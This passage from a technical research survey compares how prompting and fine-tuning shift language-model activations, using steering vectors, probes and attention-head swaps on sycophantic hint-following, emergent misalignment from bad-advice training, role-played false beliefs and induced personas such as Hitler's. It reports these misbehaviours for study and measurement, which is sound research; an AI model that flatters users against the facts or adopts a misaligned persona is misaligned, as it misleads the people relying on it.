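They then added each shift to the original model's activations at the same token and asked it 120 new questions with hints. They also tested an SFT shift measured on general prompts, not multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of questions the model answered with the hinted option.

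| Shift added to the original model | Cosine with the SFT shift, layers 12 and 14 | Share yielding, layers 12 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT shift from multiple-choice questions | 1 and 1 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| Shift from eight dialogue turns | 0.64 and 0.72 | 0.53 and 0.62 |
| SFT shift from general prompts | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Random direction | not given | 0.18 and 0.17 |
| None | none | 0.18 |

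Adding the SFT shift made the original model yield slightly more often than the fine-tuned model, which yielded on 78% of these questions. Adding the dialogue shift raised the original model's rate of yielding by about half to two-thirds as much as the SFT shift did. The SFT shift from general prompts raised it by only 10 percentage points, even though its cosine with the first SFT shift was about as high as the dialogue shift's.

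These rates are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers chose questions on which another version of Llama had already yielded. Of the 120 questions, 45 also appeared, with a different hint, among the items used to calculate the shifts. The control was a single random direction. With the SFT shift added, the base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the shift did not turn one into the other. Even so, sampling error on 120 questions is around four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.28.

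### Why similar directions can have different effects

Length is one possible explanation for the gap. Gupta and colleagues added each shift at its natural length, so the general-prompt shift may have been too short. Length is less likely to explain the dialogue shift's weaker effect, because doubling or tripling that shift never made the model yield more often.

A threshold could also matter, because the model yields only when the hinted option overtakes all the others. A shift that goes 70% of the way may therefore change very few answers. But at layer 12, the general-prompt shift did much worse than the dialogue shift, even though it had a higher cosine with the SFT shift. If only movement along the SFT shift mattered, it should have done at least as well as a dialogue shift of the same length. Either the general-prompt shift was considerably shorter, or the parts of the shifts that lie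 off the SFT direction affect yielding.

We can calculate how much the second possibility would require of those parts. Scale two shifts with a cosine of ρ to length 1. Let m be the direction midway between them and n the direction at right angles to m, pointing towards the first shift. Then

first shift = √((1 + ρ)/2) m + √((1 − ρ)/2) n

second shift = √((1 + ρ)/2) m − √((1 − ρ)/2) n.

For ρ = 0.70, the two shifts are 0.92m + 0.39n and 0.92m − 0.39n. The common direction m accounts for 85% of each shift's squared length, and n accounts for the other 15%.

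The SFT shift from multiple-choice questions raised yielding by 0.69, and the one from general prompts raised it by 0.10. If the shifts were equally long and their effects were proportional to distance, the part they share, along m, would account for the average, about 0.40, and the other part, along n, would add or subtract about 0.30. Dividing by the lengths of these parts, 0.92 and 0.39, gives an effect per unit of distance of 0.43 along m and 0.76 along n, so the smaller, non-shared part would have almost twice the effect for its length. Real effects on yielding are not this linear, but the calculation shows how two shifts can be mostly the same and still have very different effects.

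As an extreme example, suppose the first coordinate represents answering as an assistant and the second represents choosing the option that the user named. The shifts (3, 1) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 0.95, but only the first makes the model choose that option. The real general-prompt shift might similarly contain much of the change towards acting as an assistant but little of what the model needs to answer a multiple-choice question. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

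*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) demonstrates a further limitation of cosine similarity by steering one behaviour and measuring others. Steering along direction A can change behaviour B a lot while steering along direction B barely changes behaviour A. The cosine between A and B is the same in both orders, so neither it nor any other symmetric measure can predict both effects. The paper also found that similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with how much steering changed refusal. Whitening the activations gave the best forecasts for Gemma models, while the ordinary cosine gave the best for Qwen2.5-7B.

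Directions with a low cosine can also have similar average effects. In Apertus-8B, as in OLMo-3, the directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from character descriptions and from short stories had a cosine below 0.5, yet their average steering effects were almost equal, at 18.4 and 18.5. The choice of direction can still matter in use, because for each format of test prompt, the direction extracted from that format had the largest effect, with 25.9 on descriptions and 21.3 on stories.

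### Steering with each shift at equal length

To find out whether a prompt and a training run change behaviour through the same direction, researchers have to intervene on the activations. The simplest test is the one Gupta and colleagues used, with the prompt shift P and the fine-tuning shift F scaled to the same length. Researchers add each shift separately to the original model's activations, without a prompt, and measure the behaviour. Repeating this at several lengths gives a curve for each shift, so the comparison does not depend on a single length at which one shift may be just below a threshold or already at its maximum effect.

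Random directions of the same length are a minimum control. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a sycophancy direction raised a judge's sycophancy score by 26 to 27 points in two models, while random directions of the same length had no effect beyond noise. Shifts for other traits are a stricter control. If the neatness adapter's shift increases flattery as much as the flattery adapter's does, the cause is probably a component that both shifts share.

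Similar curves would show that P and F have similar effects on the measured behaviour, but not that the same part of each shift is responsible, because two different directions can both produce flattery. *How Far Can You Steer?* likewise measures the cosine between two behaviours' directions separately from how steering one behaviour affects the other.

### Removing the common part

Splitting the shifts into m and n allows a more direct test. In the 134-trait project, the typical same-trait cosine was 0.60, so the prompt and adapter shifts, each scaled to length 1, are 0.89m + 0.45n and 0.89m − 0.45n. The researcher can add 0.89m, 0.45n and −0.45n to the original model separately. If 0.89m produces nearly as much of the trait as the full shifts, and the other two produce almost none, the common part accounts for the behaviour.

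The size of the common part does not settle this. The component along m accounts for 80% of each shift's squared length, but it would account for 50% even if the two shifts were at right angles, because the midway direction always includes some of both.

Researchers should also test the parts together, because an effect may need both. For example, a base model that cannot answer in chat format must learn to do so before a hint can change its answer. If one part lets the model answer and the other makes it accept hints, removing either could stop the model from yielding to hints, and each removal alone would seem to identify the cause. Comparing the model with neither part, with each part alone and with both would reveal this dependence.

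*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) derived steering directions from several sources, including instructions to take risks and the model's own choices. Directions from both of these sources changed risk-taking. The researchers also identified twelve directions for shortcuts, such as responding to the quantities in a question, and removed them from the steering directions. The direction from instructions then kept only 32% of its effect on behaviour, while the one from the model's own choices kept 74%, so the direction from instructions had relied much more on shortcuts.

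In a related test on the model's descriptions of itself, the researchers removed the twelve directions from its activations while steering. This eliminated nearly all of the steering effect, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. That control is fairly easy to pass, because twelve random directions usually contain very little of any particular shift. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much of the shift's length as the shortcut directions do.

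The same concern applies to removing m from a prompt's or an adapter's shift. With a cosine of 0.60, the remainder is 45% as long as the original shift, so a weaker effect is not surprising. The researcher should also test the remainder rescaled to the original length. Adding m to the original model tests only whether m is sufficient for the effect. Removing m from the activations of the prompted and fine-tuned models while they run would test whether it is necessary in each.

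### Swapping shifts and components

A researcher could also replace one intervention's shift with the other's. In the fine-tuned model, they would subtract the fine-tuning shift F from the activation at one layer and add the prompting shift P. In the prompted model, they would do the reverse. If the shifts are interchangeable, neither model's behaviour should change.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared directions for two kinds of sycophancy, agreement with a user's factual errors and agreement with the user's opinions, by testing each direction on both kinds. In Gemma-3-12B, each direction steered the other kind about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, while the opinion direction changed it by 11. The opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the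 factual direction changed it by 19. The two behaviours can therefore share a direction in one model and have largely separate directions in another.

A swap at one layer does not fully remove the original intervention. The prompted model's later layers can still attend to the prompt, and the fine-tuned model's later layers still have their changed weights. If the behaviour survives the swap, these layers may have restored it. *As X, Do Y* (2026) substituted activations to study how a persona and a task combine in a prompt. It found that adding vectors worked as an approximation in some places, but that a single vector could not replace the whole prompt. Running the swap at several layers and also testing P and F in the original model makes the result easier to interpret.

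Researchers can also test the components that act on a shift. Gupta and colleagues tested attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention part. They reset the outputs of a few heads to their values without the hint and counted how many answers returned to the correct option. In the original model with eight dialogue turns, resetting six heads reversed 53% of the changed answers. In models trained with LoRA on about 200 general assistant examples, resetting eight heads reversed 54% to 73%. Resetting random sets of heads reversed at most 7%. The six heads and the eight heads both came from a group that the researchers had linked to hint-following in an already trained version of Llama.

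This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the cosine between the shifts, because it shows that the behaviour depends on these heads after both prompting and training. The heads don't fully explain the behaviour, however, as up to half of the changed answers remained. Training also doesn't appear to have created hint-following in the heads' own weights. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the base model's weights for the six heads, it yielded about as often as before (0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.80). Training may instead have changed the activations that reach the heads, which would explain why adding a vector at layer 12 was enough to activate the behaviour.

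For another question in the same study, whether reinforcement learning had strengthened the effect of hints, the researchers ran models from before and after that stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. They measured the result as

fraction transferred = (behaviour after the swap − original behaviour) / (other model's behaviour − original behaviour).

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it made the model behave like the other one. The swaps transferred 0.61 to 0.73 of the difference in both directions and in two model families. In one family, the first random control sets gave similar values when they happened to include the layer with an important hint-following head. After the researchers excluded such layers, all random sets stayed below 0.3.

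The same fraction would work for swapping P and F, with the prompted and fine-tuned models as the two ends. The two models must behave clearly differently, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. If they flatter equally often, the researcher can instead replace one shift with the other, measure how much of the flattery remains, and compare this with the amount that remains after inserting the shift for an unrelated trait.

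## Whether one direction can measure both interventions

Researchers often measure a prompted model and a fine-tuned model with the same trait direction, usually one extracted from the original model. This works only if the direction still represents the trait in both. Training and prompting can each change what a direction represents, sometimes enough to reverse its meaning.

### How a direction can stop measuring a trait

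Suppose that in some condition, candid answers have an average activation of m and flattering answers have an average of m + d. If the trait direction v has length 1, their average scores are

candid answers: m · v

flattering answers: m · v + |d| cos(d, v).

An intervention can change m, d or both. Suppose that in the original model m is (0, 0), d is (4, 0) and v is (1, 0), so candid answers score 0 and flattering ones score 4. If training adds (3, 0) to every activation for a reason unrelated to flattery, m becomes (3, 0), d stays the same, and the scores become 3 and 7. On the original scale, a candid answer now scores three-quarters of the way from candid to flattering.

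If training instead rotates d to (2.4, 3.2), the scores are 0 and 2.4. The two kinds of answer are as far apart as before, but their scores along v differ by only 60% of that distance.

Calibrating the scores separately in each condition corrects both errors. The researcher subtracts the average candid score from each score and divides by the difference between the flattering and candid averages, so candid answers average 0 and flattering ones average 1. This doesn't help if v has also come to represent something else, such as the length of the answer, because a long candid answer would then still score as flattering.

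Later layers can also respond differently to v after training, even if v still separates the two kinds of answer perfectly. Only an intervention such as steering can detect this change. A direction can also keep working despite a low cosine, as with the early pretraining directions of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which still steered the finished model. A low cosine is therefore a reason to test a direction, but not proof that it has stopped working.

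### Prompts can change a direction too

A prompt can change the direction that represents a trait, even though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this by re-extracting trait directions while models played different prompted characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the character, and the differences were consistent across traits and characters. They corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well probes worked. Trait prompts are meant to move a model away from its default assistant character, so a direction extracted from that default may become less reliable the further a prompt moves the model.

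A prompt can even reverse which answers score higher along a direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After a short exchange about it being "opposite day", the probe scored the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that its scores would no longer depend on which answer the prompt called for.

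The improved probe's scores still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. After a scripted role play about chakras, in which the model ended up describing itself as a god, the scores for questions about chakras reversed while those for basic science stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

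The probe may therefore have been working properly but measuring what is true for the role the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour this interpretation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points.

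Other directions keep the same function while the content that scores highly on them changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to work out how much it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict this from the activations. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher with a prompt for an evil character.

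The same direction also steered the choices of all six prompted characters in the steering test. Pushing one task up along it and the other down raised the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. On open-ended questions, steering along it could make the evil character more evil. The direction seems to represent whatever the current character prefers, though a researcher who had looked only at the default assistant might have called it a harmlessness direction.

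The transfer was only partial. The probe's predictions for the evil character correlated at 0.24 with that character's preferences, which is weak but better than the −0.15 from assuming that the character shared the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found similar transfer between characters that fine-tuning had created in Llama-3.1-8B, so some directions may carry over between trained characters as well as prompted ones.

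### Truth probes under role-play and training

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible ether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether the model also represents such claims as true, and compared several ways of producing the character. They chose ten historical people and five typical figures from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected.

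They induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the person's name
- SFT on 300 answers in character
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer in-character answers and then trains it on its own self-descriptions, much like the two stages of the 134-trait project.

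For comparison, they also trained models to be emergently misaligned with bad medical advice.

The probes were linear classifiers trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates truth from falsehood. In Llama at layer 56, the probes from before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine of about 0.58. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, and used the original model's probe for the prompted conditions. They calibrated the scores as

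calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements),

where s is the raw score. A score of 0 means that the model represents a claim like a typical false statement, and 1 like a typical true one.

They also tested how committed the models were to the false claims. They inserted a claim as the model's own answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether the tested model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

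| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

SFT thus produced fluent role-play without much commitment. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the SFT version of Darwin stayed in character but backed down about the ether, admitting to being "no physicist". The researchers conclude that prompting, in-context learning and SFT mostly change a model's output, while emergent misalignment changes what the model represents as true.

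The three truth scores are not directly comparable. The first two rows concern outdated beliefs, while the third concerns the denial or praise of historical atrocities. The +0.124 for character training is how much more the period beliefs rose than the matched claims at layer 30, whereas the +0.28 is a plain rise at layer 56. At layer 56, the figure for character training is +0.201. Results at that layer are also more reliable, because a probe trained on plain text could not tell true from false statements in Llama's chat format at layers 24 to 30.

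The +0.28 and the 56% also cover different claims. The truth score rose by 0.28 on average in the two categories about atrocities, but the researchers measured the 56% over all 13 categories, which included ordinary facts. The average rise over all 13 was only about 0.11. The misaligned models often defended false versions of ordinary facts too, even though the truth scores of those claims had hardly moved in Llama.

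The relationship between probe scores and behaviour also differed between types of training. In the SFT models, the chance of defending a claim was about 7% when its probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% when it was one above. In the emergently misaligned model, the score did not predict which claims within a category the model would defend. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that scores within a category varied too little to show a relationship. But the same score may also correspond to different behaviour after different training.

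### Using a different probe for each condition

Retraining the probe avoids using an outdated direction, but each condition is then measured with a different probe. Sturgeon and colleagues checked how much this mattered by also scoring the trained models with the original probe. These are the results for Llama at layer 56, with emergent misalignment measured on the denial of atrocities and character training measured by how much more scores rose for the period beliefs than for the matched claims.

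| Measurement | Emergent misalignment | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| New probe, calibrated on the trained model | +0.29 | +0.201 |
| Original probe and original calibration | +0.48 | +0.04 |
| Original probe, calibrated on the trained model | not given | +0.39 |

The effect of emergent misalignment is larger with the original probe, so retraining the probe can't explain it. The measured effect of character training ranges from almost none to large, depending on the method. The large jump between the last two rows comes from calibration alone. Character training probably brought true and false statements closer together along the original direction, so calibration divides by a smaller gap and makes every difference look larger.

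The original probe with its original calibration shows whether claims moved towards what the original model represented as true, while the new probe shows where claims lie between truth and falsehood in the trained model. A study can reasonably report either measurement, but it should use the same one for prompting and training. Here the prompted models kept the original probe while the trained models got new ones, so part of any difference between prompting and training could come from the choice of probe. The researchers could have avoided this by also training probes on the 1,600 statements with each character prompt in front of them.

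The amount of rotation is also hard to interpret. The paper contrasts a cosine of 0.58 for emergent misalignment with 0.97 for SFT, but the 0.97 comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for SFT and only 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore rotated the probe more than emergent misalignment did, so rotation is not specific to emergent misalignment.

A probe can also rotate when the average difference between true and false statements stays the same, because it gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1) and both coordinates are equally noisy. The best linear probe points along (1, 1). If training triples the standard deviation of the noise in the second coordinate, the best probe points along (1, 1/9), and the cosine between the two probes is 0.78. Researchers should therefore also compare the differences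 between average activations, which don't depend on the noise.

### Leaving the prompt in place

Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt when they evaluated the SFT and character-trained models. With the earlier notation, the shift they measured for these models was therefore

mean of [h(c + x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₀)] = P + mean of [h(c + x; θ₁) − h(c + x; θ₀)].

It contains the whole prompt shift P as well as the effect of training. The raw probe scores suggest that this matters. In Llama at layer 56, the period beliefs gained 0.86 on the matched false claims with the system prompt alone and 0.93 with SFT and the prompt together, so training added only about 0.07, roughly one standard error. With character training and the prompt together, they gained 0.56, less than with the prompt alone.

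The SFT models also had this prompt during training. A prompt that already makes the model speak like Darwin leaves it less to learn from training, which may be one reason SFT changed the truth scores so little. A clearer experiment would train without the prompt, then test the original and trained models both with and without it.

The researchers did rule out one simpler explanation, that the emergently misaligned models had received more training. They trained a version of Llama to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for a misaligned version. With 7,049 examples each, the truth score rose by 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned model, and the models defended 3.3% and 45.8% of their false claims. For Qwen with 4,000 examples, the probes found almost no difference, with truth scores rising by 0.07 for the Lovelace model and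 0.03 for the misaligned model, but the Lovelace model defended 10% of its false claims and the misaligned model defended 41%.

### Is there a common misalignment direction?

Different fine-tuned models could also have different trait directions. A 2025 study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the directions for emergent misalignment were similar across models. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice and extracted a misalignment direction from each. Nadaf recounts that these directions had cosines above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Removing one misalignment direction from the activations at every layer of the model it came from reduced that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models with different training data and adapters reduced their misaligned answers by 90% and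 78%.

Their follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), offers a reason for this agreement. A model can learn to give bad advice on just one topic, and this narrow behaviour has its own direction. But training produced it only with an added penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance, so ordinary training tends to produce that instead.

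In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the direction is general. They added models trained on insecure code and on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content, for example by turning a question about blood donation into a function that returns the same bad advice. The table gives the cosine between two models' directions, averaged over layers.

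| Original model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

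The two groups' results are compatible. Both found high cosines between models trained on ordinary advice or conversation. Low cosines appear when one dataset is code, and none of the three datasets Soligo and colleagues used included code. The best comparison is between models trained on medical advice in two formats, because only the format changed, and their cosine was just 0.46.

Li and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%. This increase is the opposite of the expected effect, but it comes from a single pair of models. Removing random directions of the same kind would show how unusual such an increase is.

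Weak training may explain some of the disagreement. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and a model that is rarely misaligned gives a less reliable direction. Other surface differences between datasets can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after only about 40 good examples, but most of this effect disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths.

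Sturgeon and colleagues found evidence that training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice have partly shared effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, each raised the truth score for claims denying atrocities, by 0.23 for code and 0.41 for medical advice. But for claims in favour of AI domination, insecure code lowered the score by 0.36 and bad medical advice had almost no effect.

Models trained on different kinds of advice seem to share attention heads as well as directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and ranked attention heads by how far they moved activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 39% to 23%, 51%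 to 13% and 42% to 11%. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. However, Haseeb and Tahir tested only nine prompts and built all three directions from the same set of the medical model's answers, which may make the models look more alike.

### Is misalignment a change of persona?

A direction from prompts is more likely to work on a misaligned model if training gives the model a persona that a prompt can also produce. Li and colleagues argue that training does not do this. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the insecure-code training data. After training on that data, the model gave less evil answers to more distant questions, and the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 across four models. The average was −0.08 with an evil system prompt and +0.43 with eight evil examples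 in the prompt.

This shows that emergent misalignment depends on the training data, but it is weak evidence against a shared persona. The prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there was no reason for their behaviour to depend on distance from it. For the eight examples, distance from those examples would be a fairer measure. Training could also activate an evil persona more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. The averages also hide large differences between models. The correlation for the evil system prompt was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma.

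Nadaf tested this more directly by using the directions from the reckless and careful system prompts on fine-tuned models. Removing these directions from the activations of an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers reduced its misalignment by 36%, while removing random directions had no such effect. So the prompted directions captured only part of what training had changed.

Removing the same directions throughout training had a much stronger effect. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, but only to 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from representing a bad character at all.

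### Checking a direction in each condition

The simplest check is to extract the direction again in every condition. Let v₀ be the direction from the original model, v_c the direction from the same model with the prompt, and v₁ the direction from the fine-tuned model without the prompt. The researcher runs the same flattering and candid answers through all three, so that differences in the text can't cause differences between the directions. If the cosines between v₀, v_c and v₁ are about as high as the cosines between directions extracted from two halves of the answers, a single direction is probably good enough. If they are much lower, the researcher should report scores with both the original and the new directions.

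Calibration needs answers that are clearly flattering or clearly not in every condition, in the same chat format as the test. The researcher should report the raw gap between these two groups as well as the calibrated scores. If the gap has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, calibration multiplies every remaining difference by ten, including noise. Ordinary questions unrelated to the trait help detect a shift in the zero point. If scores on these questions rise as much as scores on the flattering answers, the intervention has probably moved everything along v.

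Finally, the researcher can steer each model with each direction. For a direction v_i in model j,

transfer = effect of v_i in model j / effect of v_j in model j.

If v₁ raises flattery in the fine-tuned model by 30 points and v₀ of the same length raises it by 10, the transfer is 10/30, or 1/3. The fine-tuning shift's projection on v₀ may then be a poor measure of how much flattery the training caused. In the Olmo test, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment by 3.2 points, while removing the borrowed direction raised it by 10.8, so the transfer was −3.4.

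Each direction should be tested in the other model, because v₀ may work in the fine-tuned model even if v₁ does nothing in the original. The tests should also include a model whose trait score is far enough below the maximum for steering to raise it clearly. If a direction fails these tests, the researcher can still report the cosine between P and F, which doesn't require a trait direction.

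## Matching the strength of a prompt and a training run

The cosine between P and F can depend on how strong the researcher makes each intervention. Suppose a study puts eight flattering exchanges in the prompt and trains the model for three epochs (passes through the training data). Nothing makes these two amounts equivalent. Using two exchanges or ten epochs instead would change the length of the corresponding shift, and perhaps its direction.

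For example, suppose the first coordinate represents flattery and the second represents the presence of earlier exchanges in the prompt. Training shifts the activations along the first coordinate only. If a prompt with two exchanges shifts them by (1, 3), the cosine between that shift and the training shift is 0.32. If a prompt with 32 exchanges shifts them by (6, 3), the cosine is 0.89. The researcher could therefore report weak or strong agreement by choosing the number of exchanges.

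Real directions can also change with the number of examples in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, computed steering directions from prompts with up to 128 examples. The first example changed the direction sharply, and further examples moved it slowly towards the direction computed from 128 examples.

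### Four ways to match strength

| What the researcher matches | What this holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | The information available to both methods | How much the model learns from it |
| A behavioural score | The amount of the measured behaviour | All other behaviour, and the activations |
| The projection on v | Movement along the trait direction | Movement at right angles to v, and the behaviour |
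| Whole curves | Nothing, since both strengths vary | Which points on the curves to pair |

Giving both methods the same examples is simple, but the model may learn more from them through one method than the other. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, for instance, the model learned much less from training on film reviews than from having the same reviews in its prompt.

Matching a behavioural score avoids this problem, but the result depends on which score is chosen. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, the model claimed the right identity 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after SFT with the same kind of prompt, so the conditions match by that score. But when a judge rated how well the model's open-ended answers fitted the character, it scored 59 out of 100 with the prompt alone and 87 after SFT.

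Scores near 100% are also a poor basis for matching, because even a much stronger intervention can hardly raise them further. It is better to match the two methods at an intermediate score, such as flattery in half of the answers.

Matching the projection on v requires a direction that works in both models. Even then, behaviour can differ when the projections are equal, as it did for the cynical persona in the empathy study.

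Comparing whole curves takes the most work but doesn't rely on one arbitrary pair of strengths. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) used an early version of this method to compare two kinds of fine-tuning, one that words the task as a prompt and one that adds a new output layer. The researchers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and measured the average horizontal gap between the curves over the accuracies that both reached. On most tasks, the prompt wording was worth hundreds of training examples.

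The same method can pair a prompt with a training run. Suppose a prompt with 8 examples and a run of 150 training steps each produce flattery in 50% of answers, while a prompt with 32 examples and a run of 400 steps each produce it in 80%. The researcher can calculate the cosine between the two activation shifts in each pair. If it is 0.6 for both pairs, the result does not depend on the choice of 8 examples.

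### The belief-updating model

Bigelow and colleagues provide a formula for such curves, covering prompting and steering. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona, and use "belief" only for the probability that the model behaves accordingly. If that probability is p, the odds are o = p/(1 − p), and

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of steering. The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, so it is strongly negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. The constant a measures how strongly the model responds to steering, γ measures how much evidence the examples supply, and α measures how quickly additional examples lose value.

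The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log odds after seeing evidence equal the prior log odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio. That ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the concept applies than if it doesn't. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But language models' errors in predicting successive examples tend to fall as a power law, with the nth example contributing about A/n^α. Adding up N such contributions gives roughly

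A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α),

so γ = A/(1 − α).

We convert the log odds back into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), which makes the curve S-shaped. Raising the log odds from −6 to −4.5 raises p only from 0.2% to 1.1%, while raising them from −0.75 to 0.75 raises it from 32% to 68%. So evidence can accumulate steadily for a long time before the behaviour changes suddenly.

In Bigelow and colleagues' model, steering adds a·m because they assume that a linear classifier can read the belief from the activations. Moving an activation a given distance along the persona's direction then changes the log odds by the same amount for every prompt, as a change in the prior would. Under this assumption, equal projections on the direction would also mean equal behaviour.

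Here is an example with b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and a = 3. Without steering, 9 examples give log odds of −6 + 1.5 × √9 = −1.5, or a probability of 18%. Other values follow in the same way:

| Examples | Steering against the persona (m = −1) | No steering (m = 0) | Steering towards the persona (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 18% | 82% |
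| 16 | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 18% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The probability reaches 50% when the log odds are zero, which gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Without steering, N* is (6/1.5)² = 16. Steering towards the persona moves the curve left and lowers N* to 4 examples, while steering against it by the same amount moves the curve right and raises N* to 36. The first change is 12 examples and the second is 20, so a given amount of steering does not correspond to a fixed number of examples, although both steering and examples have a simple effect on the log odds.

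Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five unusual personas, including a psychopathic one and one who believes that life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to whether it would make various statements. For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation was about as high in two other small models and in Llama-3.1-70B.

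The fit is good, but most of the strengths left out of it lay between strengths that were used. With very strong steering, the formula failed and the answers approached chance. Steering also had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another small model.

Some evidence from activations supports the prompting half of this account. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of loaded dice, where the model must infer which die produced the rolls. For dice from the training set, the activation was close to a weighted average of one vector per die, with weights close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The weights also tracked the evidence when an instruction-tuned language model did Bigelow and colleagues' persona task.

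If there are only two personas, with vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and examples raise the weight on the first from w₀ to w₁, the activation shifts by

(w₁ − w₀)(θ₁ − θ₂).

More examples would make this shift longer without changing its direction, so N would not affect its cosine with F. But this may not hold when the model learns something new. For unfamiliar tasks, the small transformers used directions nearly at right angles to those for known tasks.

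### Switching persona with biographical facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, extend the belief-updating model to training. They propose that

log odds = prior + effect of training + effect of the prompt.

The test used harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as being born in Austria near the German border, written as questions and answers. No single fact identifies Hitler. Earlier work had found that training on such facts makes a model adopt Hitler's persona on unrelated topics, an effect known as weird generalisation.

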